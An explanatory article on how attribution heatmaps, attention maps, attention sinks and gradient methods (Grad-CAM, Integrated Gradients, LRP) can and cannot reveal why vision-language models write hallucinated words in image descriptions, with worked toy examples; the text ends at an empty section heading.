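# Explaining AI-Generated Image Descriptions: Heatmaps and Feature Attribution as a Check on What Models Say

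## What would a heatmap of a generated description show?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and generates text. When asked to describe a photograph, a VLM produces a description, or caption, usually a few fluent sentences long. Sometimes the description names an object that is not in the photograph, an error researchers call object hallucination. Attribution methods are one proposed way to catch this error. They score each part of the image by how much it contributed to a chosen word, then draw the scores as colours over the image to make an attribution map, or heatmap.

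Strong models make fewer errors than weak ones, but their errors are harder to see. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked descriptions from ten models one sentence at a time. They found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 7.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's (both models date from 2025), against 26.6% for ShareGPT, an open captioning model from 2023. GPT-5's descriptions averaged about 4.5 sentences, so if errors were independent, roughly one description in four would contain at least one. The errors counted include wrong colours, numbers and positions as well as invented objects.

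Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions about images, which are easier to score than free descriptions. On questions about whether an object exists, the hallucination rate was 14% for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and 9.5% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

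Suppose a photograph shows a man at a table with a plate of food in front of him and a piece of bread in his raised hand. There is no fork in the photograph, but the model describes it as "a man eating with a fork".

### How the model writes the sentence

Open VLMs typically consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model (*RI-Prune*, 2026). The encoder divides the photograph into small squares called patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for text. The language model then processes a single sequence made up of the image patches, the user's prompt and whatever it has written so far.

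The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. It computes each token only from what comes before it. To do this, it combines information from earlier positions, and an attention weight is the share given to each position. A heatmap of these weights can mislead because some positions, called attention sinks, receive large weights regardless of what they contain.

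Write $I$ for the image, $q$ for the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the description. The probability of the whole description is then a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook on VLMs, presents it as the usual language-model formula with the image added to the conditions. In the example, the last factor is the probability of "fork" given the photograph, the prompt and the words "a man eating with a". All three can raise that probability, but only the photograph is evidence of whether there is a fork.

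### Words that the text supplies

Few words plausibly follow "a man eating with a", and "fork" is probably the most common. A model trained on a large amount of text will give "fork" a high probability even when the picture is blank. This tendency to produce a word because the preceding text makes it likely is called the language prior.

In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) asked whether an early video captioner that produced the word "woman" had recognised a woman in the video, or had produced the word just because "A woman" is a likely way to start a sentence.

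In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioner that produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. To study such errors, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image-only model listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text-only model's first guess for the last word was "fork", followed by "spoon" and "bowl". The researchers then tested versions of one captioner with different components removed, and found that the versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to those of the text-only model.

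They also found that an invented word affects the words after it. When they blocked a captioner from naming absent objects, the words following the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time. In one case, an invented "cat" had led to an invented "chair". These captioners were small recurrent networks, and their error rates are out of date, but the same mechanism appears in VLMs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that descriptions with invented objects score higher on a measure of how often their objects appear together in other descriptions. To test how likely sentences were based on language alone, Saito and colleagues paired them with randomly chosen images and had a large open model, Llama-4, compute their likelihood. The sentences that annotators had marked as wrong were more likely than the correct ones.

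Position in the text is a poor guide to error, even though it seems natural to expect the prior to take over as a description gets longer. *CRoPS* (2026) argues that the later stages of generation depend mainly on the text, and *PAS* (2025) starts from a related hypothesis, that invented objects depend too much on the words already written while real ones depend more on the image. But in the VLM descriptions that Saito and colleagues collected, first sentences had the fewest errors, the second to fourth tended to have the most, and the rate fell again after the sixth, perhaps because long descriptions end in general remarks that are hard to get wrong.

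### Why a sentence is harder to attribute than a label

Heatmaps were already popular for explaining image classifiers. A classifier gives one score to each label on a fixed list, and a heatmap for "dog" shows which pixels raised the dog score. A description has one output per token. Some tokens, such as "a" and "with", don't correspond to any part of the picture, so there is no correct region for a map to mark. Others, such as "fork", should correspond to a region but may get their probability from the language prior.

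The difficulty remains when the maps for individual words are combined into one for the whole sentence. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) point out that a simple average over all tokens includes many already determined by grammar. They also note that many VLMs process the image at several resolutions or through several encoders, so values inside the model can't be reliably matched to places in the image.

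Comparing descriptions is also difficult in practice, because a model may write a different sentence once part of the photograph is hidden. Xing and colleagues asked the open model LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it named Leonardo da Vinci. Given a fully blurred copy, it named Vincent van Gogh in a sentence with a different structure. The words in the two answers don't line up, so they can't be compared one by one.

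The usual solution is fixed-prefix scoring. The researcher keeps the original text unchanged, alters the image, and has the model compute how probable each original word is now. (The prefix of a word is everything written before it.) Since the model has nothing to generate, one pass through the network scores the entire text. With $\tilde{I}$ for the altered image, Xing and colleagues measure the image's effect on token $y_t$ as a log-likelihood ratio:

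$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \tilde{I}, q, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let "man" have probability 0.70 with the photograph and 0.10 with a blurred copy, and let "fork" have 0.60 and 0.50. The ratios are about 1.95 for "man" and 0.18 for "fork". The picture matters a lot for "man" and hardly at all for "fork", given that "a man eating with a" is already there.

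Real text contains many tokens like this "fork". In the answer about Leonardo, blurring barely changed the probabilities of "painting", "was" and "by". It also barely changed the probabilities of the later pieces of the painter's name, which follow from spelling once the name has begun.

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, did the same with free descriptions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects, and computed each token's probability with the clean photograph and with a very noisy copy. Their measure divides the difference between the two probabilities by the larger one. They classed a token as image-invariant if the result was between −0.25 and 0.25. (The "fork" above would score 0.17.) Most tokens depended little on the image, and most of the objects in the descriptions,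 both real and invented, fell in the invariant class.

Shen and colleagues also report that about 95% of the invented objects appeared within three tokens of an image-invariant token, and take this as a sign that the errors come from language generation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if most tokens are invariant, nearly every word has one close by, including the correct words.

Descriptions still depend on the picture. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that removing the image from the model's computation after an early layer made captioning much worse in every model tested. The two results are compatible if the picture has much of its influence before the model reaches the word in question. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, found that a model depends less on direct access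 to the image once the text supplies the visual details it needs. They also found that two runs with identical text so far can differ in how much they still need the image, depending on whether the model had access to it while processing the question. So the model's internal states for earlier text can carry visual information forward.

A heatmap for "fork" may leave out some of the image's influence on that word. The man's raised hand may have led the model to "eating", and "eating" may then have led it to "fork". Fixed-prefix scoring keeps "eating" in place even when the photograph is altered, so it measures only what the image adds beyond the words already written. The hand's effect on the choice of "eating" belongs in the map for that word, which a person checking "fork" may never open.

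### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness, which is how well they match what the model relied on, and their plausibility, which is how convincing they look to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language models and gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasoning that the model never used, and the paper suggests this may be the worst case.

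*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Researchers often measure it by comparing the parts an explanation highlights with the parts people have marked. For a heatmap, that usually means checking whether the colour covers the named object. This check is possible for "man" but not for "fork", because the image contains no fork.

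Faithfulness is harder to test. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. For images, a common proxy is to delete or reveal the highest-scored regions and record how the word's probability changes.

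### Influence, truth and usefulness

It is easy to take a heatmap as the answer to three questions at once:

- Did this region influence the word?
- Is the word true of the image?
- Can a person judge its truth faster or better with the map than without it?

Suppose the heatmap for "fork" highlights the man's hand and the plate, and hiding the hand lowers the probability of "fork". The map is then faithful in showing that the hand influenced the word, but the word is still false. The model may have relied on the hand near the mouth and the plate of food, which are good evidence of a meal and fair evidence of cutlery. A user who looks at the highlighted hand may notice the bread and delete "fork", but a user in a hurry may see colour where a fork would be and accept the word. Only experiments with users can show which happens more often.

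If the photograph did show a fork beside the plate, half under a napkin, the model might still write "fork" because of the words before it. A faithful heatmap would then be nearly blank, and a person who treated the blank map as a warning would delete a correct word.

Xing and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in question answering when they checked 100 samples for whether the answer was right and whether the region behind it looked sensible to a person. Models often failed questions about reasoning and spatial relations even when the map marked the right region. Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, did well on counting questions even though its maps often marked regions that made little sense to people. The judgements were subjective and the sample was small, but the results are enough to show that people can't tell whether an answer is right just from how sensible its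 region looks.

Even influence has more than one meaning. A region may be sufficient on its own to make a word likely, or it may be necessary for the word to appear. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores regions on both and adds the two scores. The hand, for instance, might be sufficient for "fork" but not necessary, if the plate alone would also have led the model to write it.

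The colours can mislead too. The early method of Ramanishka and colleagues rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 for display, so the strongest region for a word gets the brightest colour even when its influence is tiny. The method also accepts any sentence a user types, whether or not the model wrote it. A person could type "a man eating with a fork" for a picture of an empty beach and still get a map with a bright spot somewhere on the sand. A bright spot alone is therefore not evidence for the word. To judge whether it matters, a reader needs to know how much the probability changed, which the heatmap alone does not show.

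### Who wants the check

Developers mostly care about influence because they want to find and fix faults. A faithful map of a wrong answer is useful to them even if it looks strange, while a map that only looked reasonable would hide the fault. Chen and colleagues examined wrong yes-or-no answers about whether an object was present. In one image, InternVL3.5, an open VLM, failed to recognise a spoon that a fork partly covered. Their method marked the head of the fork, and when they removed that region, the model identified the spoon. A developer could respond by, for example, collecting more training images with overlapping cutlery. They also traced LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard to a surfboard.

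A radiologist reading a draft report has a different need, because they can see the X-ray and have to decide whether each finding is really there, preferably in less time than it takes to write the report from scratch. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, automatic keyword matching flagged hallucinations in 71.1% of outputs from GPT-5.1 and 71.2% from Gemini 3 Flash. A language model acting as judge found at least one error with direct clinical impact in between 36.4% and 80.2% of outputs, depending on the model tested. The judge's severity ratings fell within one point of human ratings on 97.1% of the samples that both had rated, but that is a loose standard when a rating of 3 already means "severe". Even if the true rates are much lower, a radiologist could not sign such drafts unread. A heatmap that marks where a finding comes from might speed up the reading, but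 it might also make a false finding more convincing if it highlights a part of the lung where such a finding would be common.

People who cannot see an image depend most on its description and have the fewest ways to check it. Rohrbach and colleagues cite an earlier study of how visually impaired people react to automatic captions, in which some preferred fuller descriptions and others preferred correct ones. An invented fork is an obvious problem for the second group. People who cannot see the photograph can neither compare the description with it nor use a colour overlay. They would need a check in another form, such as speech or touch, or help from someone who can see the picture.

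## Do attention weights show where the model looked?

The easiest heatmap to make uses attention weights, which a captioning model already computes as it writes. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a captioner that gave every location in a photograph a weight for each word, and they drew those weights over the picture as white patches. Attention heatmaps became a standard illustration of what a captioner does.

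Their captioner turned the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of vectors, $a_1, \ldots, a_{196}$. A recurrent network then wrote the caption word by word and kept a running summary of its progress, the hidden state $h$. Before each word $t$, a small network scored every location using the latest hidden state. A softmax function turned the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the captioner took a weighted average of the grid:

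$$e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(a_i, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{196} \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad \hat{z}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i$$

In soft attention, the heatmap for word $t$ is the set of weights $\alpha_{t1}, \ldots, \alpha_{t,196}$, which Xu and colleagues enlarged by a factor of 16 and blurred. This processing gives their figures a smooth appearance, but the model worked with 196 coarse cells.

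In this design the weights are fairly good evidence of where a word's visual information came from, because everything the network newly reads from the image passes through $\hat{z}_t$. But the network also has image information from its starting state, which came from an average of the whole grid, and from its memory of what it read for earlier words. Training affected the maps too, because Xu and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the model to give each location about the same total attention over the whole caption. A patch of sky may therefore light up for some word partly because ignoring the sky throughout the caption would have increased the penalty.

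They judged the maps by eye and found that they matched human intuition, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. They also showed maps for mistaken captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand", and suggested that the highlighted region can hint at why the model made the mistake.

### Words that need no fresh look

Because the weights always sum to one, even "of" gets a heatmap. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, gave their captioner an alternative, a vector called the visual sentinel, which it computes from its own memory. The softmax now runs over 49 image regions plus the sentinel. If $\beta_t$ is the sentinel's weight, $s_t$ the sentinel and $c_t$ the weighted average of the image regions, the network receives

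$$\hat{c}_t = \beta_t s_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, c_t$$

When $\beta_t$ is 1, the network takes nothing new from the image. Lu and colleagues called $1 - \beta_t$ the visual grounding probability of the word. They trained the model on ordinary captions without labeling which words are visual, so it had to learn the distinction itself.

The values were mostly as hoped. "Red", "woman" and "snowboard" scored above 0.9, and "of" scored low. "A" scored high at the start of a sentence, where the model needs the image to tell one thing from several, and low in "on a table". "Phone" scored fairly low, although phones are visible objects, because "cell" usually comes just before it. The "fork" in "a man eating with a fork" is also easy to predict from the words before it.

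$1 - \beta_t$ roughly measures how much the captioner newly drew on particular image regions at step $t$. The image can still influence a word when this value is low, because the sentinel comes from the captioner's memory, which received a summary of the whole image at every step.

Lu and colleagues also checked where the attention fell. They drew a box around the largest highlighted area for an object word and compared it with the box that annotators had drawn around the object. They divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.373, compared with 0.362 for a version without the sentinel. The match was good for cats and buses but poor for frisbees and surfboards, which the researchers attributed to the coarse 7 × 7 grid.

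### From one map to a thousand

Those captioners had one attention step per word. A current VLM has many layers, each with several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights over the image patches and the text so far. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for every token.

In each head, every position has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$, and the head's output is a weighted sum of the values:

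$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A heatmap of attention shows $\alpha$ and leaves out $v$. A patch with weight 0.5 and a value of size 0.1 adds no more to the output than a patch with weight 0.05 and a value of size 1.

Positions in an attention map are also harder to interpret than they look. The vision encoder has already let all the patches exchange information, so the vector at the plate may contain something about the hand. Researchers must also choose which word position to read the weights from. A VLM picks "fork" at the position of the previous word, "a". *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead draws the map for a word from the word's own position, which a model processes only after it has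 chosen the word. At any position, the same weights help determine the probabilities of "fork", "spoon" and every other token, so they are not specific to one candidate word.

To get a single picture, researchers usually average the heads, pick a layer, or both. A more elaborate option is attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which follows attention down through all the layers to the input. It has to account for residual connections: each layer adds its output to what a position already held, so a position keeps much of its own content. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to an image classifier. At each layer $\ell$ the method averages the heads into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, mixes it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ (which stands for the content a position keeps), and multiplies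 the results across the $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\, \bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\, I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

In layer 1 of a two-layer example model, the plate patch gives 60% of its attention to the hand patch and 40% to itself, and the word position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the word position gives 80% to the plate and 20% to itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, the plate's row in layer 1 is 0.3 for the hand and 0.7 for itself, and the word's row in layer 2 is 0.4 for the plate and 0.6 for itself. Rollout then assigns 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the hand and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the plate. The method is designed to capture indirect contributions like the hand's, which reaches the word position only through the plate.

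The half-and-half mix is an assumption, and rollout ignores the values just as a plain attention map does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's output as an approximation of how information spreads, separate from what happens to the model's internal states. Rollout also gives the same map for every possible output. This is a serious limit for descriptions, since a user wants to know why the model wrote "fork" and not "spoon".

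Rollout was designed for classifiers. *AtMan* (2023) tested it on a model that generates text and reported large artefacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because each position in such a model can attend only to earlier ones. On OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs, rollout reached an average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output.

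### Patches that attract attention whatever the word

Averaged attention maps from VLMs often have a few bright spots in unexpected places. When Kang and colleagues drew maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same patches were bright whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and most were in the background. These patches are called visual attention sinks. Language models also have attention sinks in text, where the first token or a punctuation mark receives a large share of attention. A common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is useful.

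Kang and colleagues found that the odd patches resemble the first text token in their internal vectors as well as in their attention weights. Both have extreme values in the same few coordinates, which are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA-2, the language model they give as the base of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers divided the larger of a patch's two values by the root mean square of its whole vector and counted the patch as a sink if the result was at least 20. Blocking the text from attending to the sinks hardly changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably.

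A sink can dominate a heatmap even when it holds less attention than the object of interest. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so with uniform attention each would hold 1/576, or about 0.17%, of the attention on the image. Suppose a one-patch sink on the wall holds 100 times the uniform share, or about 17%, while the man's raised hand covers 12 patches at 10 times the uniform share each, or about 21% in total. If the colours are scaled to the brightest patch, the hand appears at only a tenth of the sink's brightness.

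Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) used this factor of 100 to define sinks in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They tested ten VLMs from four families on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, with a box around the object each question is about. An image token (a patch as the language model receives it) counted as a sink if it lay outside the box and held at least 100 times its uniform share of attention. The threshold is less strict for larger images because they have more patches, which makes the uniform share smaller. The Qwen3-VL models divided a V\* photograph into about 3,300 patches, so a token needed only 3% of the attention on the image to reach the threshold.

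In seven of the ten models, sinks accounted for between 24% and 81% of the image attention at the layer where they were strongest. The language model seems to affect this share more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks accounted for 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other.

### Removing the sinks

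Every text prompt has its own sink, usually the first token. Zhang and colleagues found that a patch becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. They subtracted the average image key from both keys, then measured the alignment with cosine similarity. This measure separated sinks from other patches almost perfectly in all seven models. The size of the patch's internal vector, a measure from earlier work including that of Kang and colleagues, worked well in some model families and failed in others.

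To test whether the alignment causes the attention, they edited keys in four models. Taking the shared direction out of the sinks' keys removed the attention those sinks received, while taking out a random direction did almost nothing. For Pixtral-12B, they had to move the sink's key to the median of the image keys instead, because all its image keys are offset in this direction. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 91% to 97% of the image attention.

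The same idea gives a way to clean a heatmap. If $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key and $k_j$ is the key of a patch whose similarity exceeds 0.5, the edit is

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \Big( \langle k_j, \hat{u} \rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'} \langle k_{j'}, \hat{u} \rangle \Big)\, \hat{u}$$

where $\langle k_j, \hat{u} \rangle$ is the size of the key's component along $\hat{u}$, and the median runs over all image patches. The patch keeps its value and the rest of its key, and loses only what made it attract every query. If more than 2% of the patches in a layer pass the threshold, the method leaves that layer alone.

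| Model | Sinks' share of image attention at the peak layer | Brightest patch inside the box, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

In these four models, the map changed a lot but the answers hardly changed. The freed attention went back to the text sink. The object in the box gained none, and became the brightest patch only because the image sinks no longer outranked it. The answers hardly changed because the image sinks' values contributed little to the attention output. At the peak layer, these sinks held 29% to 77% of the image attention in this measurement but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the output.

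Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler method, blanking out the brightest patches in the finished map, recovered less than half of the improvement in the Qwen3-based models. In the three models without strong sinks, it made the map worse because 25% to 86% of the patches above the threshold lay on the object.

Gemma-4, a family of open models from Google, is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text and patches, so the question cannot attend to the text sink, and a few image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have values of normal size, and the model uses them. The edit noticeably changed Gemma-4's output on V\* and did not make its heatmap cleaner. Sinks are therefore safe to ignore only in some models, and a reader can't tell from a heatmap whether theirs is one of them.

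Researchers also disagree about whether sinks contain any information. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, separate sinks that arise in the language model from sinks that come from the vision encoder. When they used LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model to turn individual patches into words, the encoder's sinks tended to produce the main subject of the photograph, such as "cat" or "person". With only these patches as visual input, the model did well on questions about the image as a whole. If this is right, a heatmap for "cat" that highlights a patch of wall could correctly show where the model read "cat", even though no cat is there.

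Fan, Tong and colleagues dispute this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026). Across 1,000 images, the average vectors of the encoder's sinks were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and removing all the sinks left LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score at 52.8, compared with 52.7 before. The results conflict less than they seem to. The model can do without the sinks when it has the other patches, but the sinks could still hold a rough summary that those patches repeat. The very high similarity might also come from a few extreme coordinates that all sinks share and that hide smaller differences. But the two groups also disagree about how much attention the sinks receive. Luo and colleagues report that the encoder's sinks draw about seven times the attention of an ordinary patch, while Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely disregards them.

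### Which layers follow the question

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a VLM one photograph and three prompts, asking for the price of an espresso, the time, and a description of the scene. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same patches for all three prompts. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board for the price and to the wall clock for the time, and spread out for the description. To measure this more generally, they took the 5% of patches with the most attention in each layer and computed how much these sets overlapped between prompts.

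Zhang and colleagues agree about the middle layers, finding that attention in Qwen3-VL-8B depended most on the question at layers 18 to 21 of 36. The brightest patch in the uncleaned map was on the right object in 80% of the photographs at the best layer, and in none at the layer with the strongest sinks. The two papers differ about the end of the network. Song and Yoo find fixed attention in the final layers, while Zhang and colleagues report that sinks fade in the last layer of every model except Pixtral-12B. They studied different models and used different measures, and a set of patches can stay the same between prompts without any of them reaching 100 times the uniform share.

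A single map averaged over all the layers therefore mixes attention that follows the question with attention that does not, and averaging over heads does the same. Either average can hide the parts of a VLM that locate objects well. Kang and colleagues ranked heads by the share of their image attention that went to patches other than sinks. For the question "Is there a skateboard in this image?", the high-ranked heads tended to focus on the relevant region, while the low-ranked heads had scattered attention. Zhang and colleagues found heads that gave the object 10 to 30 times the attention it would get if attention were spread uniformly, in the same layers where other heads gave most of their attention to sinks.

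### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated this question about text models before today's VLMs existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. But in a range of language tasks, the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance scores, and Jain and Wallace could find very different weights that gave equivalent predictions.

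Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model because the weights cannot be changed independently of the rest. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a measure of how much the weights vary when the same model is trained from different random starting points. They found that alternative weights did exist but performed poorly in a simple diagnostic model. This shows that learned weights contain useful information, but not that they explain each prediction.

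Evidence from VLMs partly supports both sides. The key edit of Zhang and colleagues produced a very different map but practically the same answer, which is close to what Jain and Wallace had in mind. Here the lack of effect also has an explanation, which is that sinks have small values. Attention to other patches does affect the output. When Kang and colleagues moved attention from the sinks to the rest of the image in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers. Song and Yoo strengthened attention to a relevant region in one layer of the same model and raised its accuracy on questions about text in images from 44.0% to 54.6%. Strengthening attention to a random region of the same size gave 43.1%.

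Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where the prompt names the object and a box shows where it is. There is less evidence for free descriptions. When Kang and colleagues restricted their shift to heads that focus on the image, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. This suggests that attention has a small effect on which objects a caption names, but it does not show that the map for any given word is right.

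Choosing a good head is also harder for a description. If a researcher picks the head whose map best covers the named objects, its maps will look plausible because they were selected for that. For "fork", the image has no object to cover. Suppose the cleaned map from a middle layer is bright on the man's hand and plate. The model did read from those patches just before it wrote "fork", but the map would be the same for "spoon", and it does not show how much the probability of "fork" depended on those patches.

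*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests using the weights to diagnose a fault when a model focuses on the wrong part of its input. Even this modest use needs care with VLMs, because a bright spot on an empty wall may be a harmless attention sink. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to find which inputs mattered for a prediction, when other methods exist for that purpose. One reason is that the model already computes the weights when it generates the description. Some methods multiply the weights by gradients, which do differ between "fork" and "spoon".

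## How do gradient and activation methods trace a word back to the image?

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one value inside the model changed slightly. To explain "fork", researchers usually start from its logit, the raw score the model gives the token before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. They run the network's calculation in reverse (a backward pass) to get the gradient of that logit with respect to the numbers that represent the image. "Spoon" has its own logit and gradients, so its map can differ from the one for "fork".

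A logit is an imperfect target because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If the plate raises the logits of "fork" and "spoon" by the same amount, it doesn't favour either word over the other, but the map for "fork" will still highlight the plate. These methods are also white-box, meaning they need the model's internal values, so an outside user cannot run them on a closed model such as GPT-5.

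### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM comes from image classification. A vision network represents each cell of the image as a list of numbers, and each place in that list is a channel, which may respond to a texture, a shape or something harder to name. Let $A_{ik}$ be the value of channel $k$ in cell $i$, and let $z$ be the logit of the word. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each channel over all $n$ cells and uses the averages as weights:

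$$w_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ik}}, \qquad H_i = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k w_k A_{ik}\Big)$$

Here is a toy case with two channels and two cells, the man's hand and the wall behind him:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the hand | 2 | 1 |
| Value at the wall | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient at the hand | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gradient at the wall | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average gradient (the weight) | 0.4 | −0.2 |

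The hand scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The wall scores 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which the formula replaces with 0. The heatmap shows a bright hand and a blank wall, but doesn't show that the wall counted against the word.

The averaging also loses the location of each gradient. If the gradients of channel 1 had been 0 at the hand and 0.8 at the wall, their average would still be 0.4 and the map would be the same, even though a small change to channel 1 at the hand would not have affected the word.

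*SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs in surgery, applies Grad-CAM to one generated token at a time, using the gradient of that token's logit. It treats the resulting map only as a soft measure of interpretability, because the map may show where a model focuses without capturing the reasoning behind the word.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can make an important feature look irrelevant. Suppose the logit of "plate" rises by one point as a round-edge feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the feature's value in the photograph is 2, the gradient there is zero, even though setting the feature to 0 would lower the logit by one point.

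Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image $I^b$, often a blank one, and moving towards the real image $I$ in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the total change in each input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (I_i - I^b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial I_i}\big(I^b + \alpha (I - I^b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The feature changed by 2, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the missing point. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the logits for the photograph and the baseline.

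The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel has $I_i - I^b_i = 0$ and scores zero, so a black cat could be nearly invisible in the map for "cat". The method also has to run the model on a series of partly faded images, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit at the output, divides it among the values in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the input. The shares in every layer should add up to the logit, a property that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls layer-wise conservation. LRP dates from 2015 and, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), was first used to score individual pixels in image classifiers.

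Suppose unit $j$ computes $z_j$ as a sum of inputs $y_i$ times weights $w_{ij}$, and has received relevance $R_j$ from above. A common rule gives input $i$ the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{y_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the hand contributes +4 to a unit and the wall contributes −1, then $z_j = 3$. With $R_j = 3$ and $\epsilon$ ignored, the hand receives 4 and the wall −1. Relevance can therefore be negative, which marks evidence against the word.

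More than one way of dividing the relevance satisfies conservation. Another common rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, and in this example it would give the hand 3 and the wall 0. Both results add up to 3, so the researcher has to choose between the rules on other grounds.

### What these methods found in early captioners

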